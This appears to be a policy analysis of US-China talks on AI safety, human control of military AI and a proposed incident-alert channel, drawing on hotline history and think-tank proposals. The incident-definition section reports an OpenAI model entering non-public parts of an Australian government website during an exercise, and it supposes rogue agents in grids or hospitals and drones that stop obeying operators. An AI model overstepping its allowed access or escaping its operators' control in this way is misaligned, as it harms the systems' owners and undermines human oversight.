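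Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together against the security risks of AI and ensure it always stays under human control.

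Trump and Xi differ less than their statements suggest. Trump was rejecting rules made by many countries, but he accepted some of the coordination between the US and China that Xi was asking for. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition".

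The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described the agreement differently, as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

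A promise that people will make every military decision is very different from a promise that they will make the decision to launch major operations. A warship's defences may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and some systems can fire without waiting for a person. The first promise would forbid this. The second would allow it, and would also allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack.

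The Chinese state news agency's English account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's general remark about human control but no agreement on military AI. China may have agreed to more than it announced, since governments often leave things out of such accounts. But its silence makes the promise weaker, because a public commitment can be harder to abandon and Xi has made none that matches Bessent's description. In Lima, both governments had published the same promise. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

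### Is anyone at the other end?

Neither government has publicly reported a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that they had not announced a date. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately. If only the presidents talked, the governments technically kept their promise but did not hold the detailed discussion of testing that Bessent had described.

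There is also no public evidence that the incident channel is in use. On 10 November Bessent spoke of it as something the two countries were still establishing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two governments have not announced who will staff it, what each side must report, or what should happen after an alert. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) raised some of these questions the day after the summit.

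Defining an incident is the hardest part. At the pre-summit talks, the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If it had done the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would surely have wanted to know, but American officials might have decided that access to statistics was not a national security threat. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

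A channel for warnings can also make silence more alarming. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a hospital's network and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They believe Washington would warn them of 60% of accidents before they noticed, and that an attacker would send a false warning of an accident only 5% of the time.

- If a warning arrives first, the chance that it was an accident rises from 50% to about 92%.
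- If no warning arrives, the chance of an accident falls to about 30%.

The second result is a problem if Washington is less reliable than Beijing believes. American officials would usually depend on a company to notice the escape and tell them quickly. If they warned Beijing of only one accident in ten, and Beijing expected more, most accidents would look to Beijing like probable attacks. If Beijing knew how unreliable the warnings were, silence would barely change its estimate of the likelihood of an attack. The two governments would therefore do better to promise a few kinds of alert that they can deliver than to promise prompt warning of every serious incident.

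In a 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. This definition was usable because everyone knew what a nuclear weapon was and each side kept count of its own. AI systems are far more numerous and fail every day, and private companies run most of them. A list of particular events might therefore work better than a general rule. It could include an AI agent that breaks into the other country's power grid, or a military drone that stops obeying its operators near the other country's forces.

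### Earlier calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had crisis lines since 1998, when they agreed on one between their presidents. A year later, after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin to apologize, but Jiang did not take his call for about a week. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the Americans to make an emergency landing there. Senior Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls for hours.

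In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up their own hotline. Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said the balloon was spying, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon blown off course. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing had already cancelled several kinds of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two militaries restored high-level contact only after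 Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

These failures had political rather than technical causes. Chinese officers may have little authority to talk until the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position, which takes time. Beijing also shows displeasure by refusing calls. And some Chinese strategists dislike crisis lines because they think making American patrols near China safer will encourage more of them. The AI channel could fail for any of these reasons, especially if the first serious incident involved military software or happened near Taiwan.

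Routine messages have a better record. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff work around the clock and exchange notices in agreed formats about missile launches and other events. A duty officer can send such a notice without asking a president for a decision. China has occasionally done something similar, as when it gave the United States some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. An AI channel is more likely to survive a quarrel if it relies on technical staff filling in a form, as these centers do, than if it depends on ministers being willing to talk to each other.

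### What should they talk about?

Experts disagree mostly about how much the talks should cover. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation, on cyberattacks, the use of AI to make weapons, and reliability failures. They would exclude export controls, policy on open-source models, and Chinese access to American models. To avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks, they want each government to send both senior officials and technical experts.

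The Carnegie Endowment also rejects any deal that would trade "chips for safety", and considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. The argument for keeping chips out of the talks is that China's promises about safety would be hard to check, and the US could not take the chips back. The weakness is that Chinese officials went to Geneva mainly to seek relief from chip controls, so they have less reason to attend a technical exchange. They still have some reason, since a dangerous AI agent could do as much damage in Shanghai as in Chicago. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two sides to share incident reports and methods of testing models with each other, according to aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. She adds that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become, which is the security dilemma applied to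 AI.

Reciprocity is hard because good tests can reveal dangerous knowledge. An American laboratory could safely tell China that it checks whether its models help with making a virus, but showing which questions the models answered too well might help someone make one. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he expects distrust to hinder even that.

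The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, favoured talks on military AI in May 2026. Such talks would address the accidents most likely to start a war, and if Bessent's account is accurate, the presidents have already begun them. But scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, think secrecy, distrust and the difficulty of verification leave little room for concrete cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons. They would rather develop the principles that both governments already accept. For instance, the two governments could clarify the Lima promise by saying whether a leader who approves a machine's recommendation without seeing any other evidence has exercised human control.

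Chatham House, the London institute, proposed a wider strategic dialogue that same month. This could help because chips, military AI and Taiwan affect one another, so talks about one may fail if negotiators cannot discuss the others. But wider talks can collapse for more reasons. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Narrow talks can also collapse over unrelated disputes, as when Beijing suspended climate talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

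A narrow technical exchange seems the most achievable, but it cannot avoid military questions entirely. To define an AI incident, officials will soon have to decide whether a faulty drone counts. If they leave out military systems, the exchange will not cover the events for which a quick explanation matters most. The militaries' promised memorandum on crisis communication could fill that gap if it covered autonomous weapons, but its scope is not public.

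Both countries also need officials to carry on the work between summits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that each needs agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize action. Otherwise, it warns, the leaders' approval will produce "a channel rather than a process". Continuity is a particular problem for the United States because its senior officials can change every four years, as they did between the Lima and Beijing meetings. Trump and Xi will next have an opportunity to appoint people in mid-December, when they expect to meet again in Miami at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

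### Britain and Russia

Other governments have an interest in these talks but do not take part in them. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and hopes to use that role to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

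The part about incidents could help Washington and Beijing directly, because both might find it easier to accept a definition from a third country than one from their rival. Xi's calls for cooperation suggest that China might be willing to discuss such a compact. The United States is the greater obstacle. It has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan notes, and in Shenzhen Trump repeated his opposition to global rules. Burnham may have more success with a voluntary statement of principles than with anything that looks like regulation.

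Russia belongs to the G20 but not to the US-China dialogue or its channel, and it has generally resisted new international limits on military AI. In December 2023 it was one of only four countries to vote against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States voted for the resolution and China abstained. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. China made a similar commitment in Lima, leaving Russia as the only one of the five long-established nuclear powers that had not. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so a false alarm in Moscow would be at least as dangerous as one in Beijing. After Shenzhen, Trump spoke hopefully of a three-way meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin, according to BigGo Finance, but AI may not be on the agenda.

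### Could AI have helped the negotiators?

Human officials conducted all these talks about AI. They may have used AI to translate documents or prepare for meetings, but neither government has said so, and nothing suggests that AI carried proposals between the two sides. The talks therefore do not test whether AI makes a good mediator, though they do show what kinds of problems it would have faced.

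Some of the problems in the talks came from poor preparation or unclear wording, which AI might have eased. Before Geneva, a model given both governments' statements could have predicted that the Chinese would raise export controls, and recommended that the Americans bring someone able to discuss them. An experienced diplomat could have given the same advice, and perhaps one did. In November, a model could have flagged that Bessent had described two different promises about military AI, and recommended that the governments publish one text in both languages. If the incident channel opens, AI could translate technical alerts quickly, though a person would still need to check the translations.

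The larger obstacles were deliberate choices by both governments. Trump did not want global rules, and Beijing had refused Austin's call although it understood the request. American officials had considered trading chips for safety promises and rejected the idea because of what they would have to give up. A machine might have found a bargain that the officials had missed, such as a small easing of chip controls in return for access to Chinese safety tests, but it would have faced the same objection.
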